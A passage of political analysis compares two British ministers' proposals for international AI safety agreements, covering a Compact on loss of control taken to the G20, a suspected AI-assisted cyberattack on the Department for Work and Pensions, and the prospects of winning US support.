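The two proposals are similar. Both rely on Britain to convene the talks, use the word "guardrails", and aim for agreement before a disaster. But no available source traces Burnham's proposal to Cooper's essay. Burnham pointed to AISI and his conversations with the heads of AI companies, and Cooper had moved to the health department by then. The same officials and the same alarming test results could easily have led two ministers in one party to similar conclusions.

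Burnham settled some of the details Cooper left open. He chose a forum and a date, and he wants developers to report incidents and accept outside checks. He did not say what would happen to a country that signed the Compact and then let its companies ignore it.

The most important change is in the danger Britain is raising abroad. Burnham took loss of control to the G20, but he is treating misuse largely as a problem for British defences. On the day he announced the Compact, his government was dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He responded with domestic measures: an urgent investigation, a review of every department's defences, £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, and a bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

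This division of labour is better than Cooper's. Britain can protect its own computers without China's permission, and rivals have more reason to cooperate on preventing loss of control of AI, which Chinese leaders have said for years worries them.

But a deal on loss of control may be harder to sell in Washington. Trump has called warnings about AI's existential dangers a "HOAX", though Stanciuc reports that he accepts some of the risks. A rule against losing control would also apply directly to the leading companies' most valuable work, which increasingly involves using AI to build better AI. Burnham has to persuade Trump that American companies might build something they can't control, whereas Cooper could have asked him to join her against terrorists and hackers.
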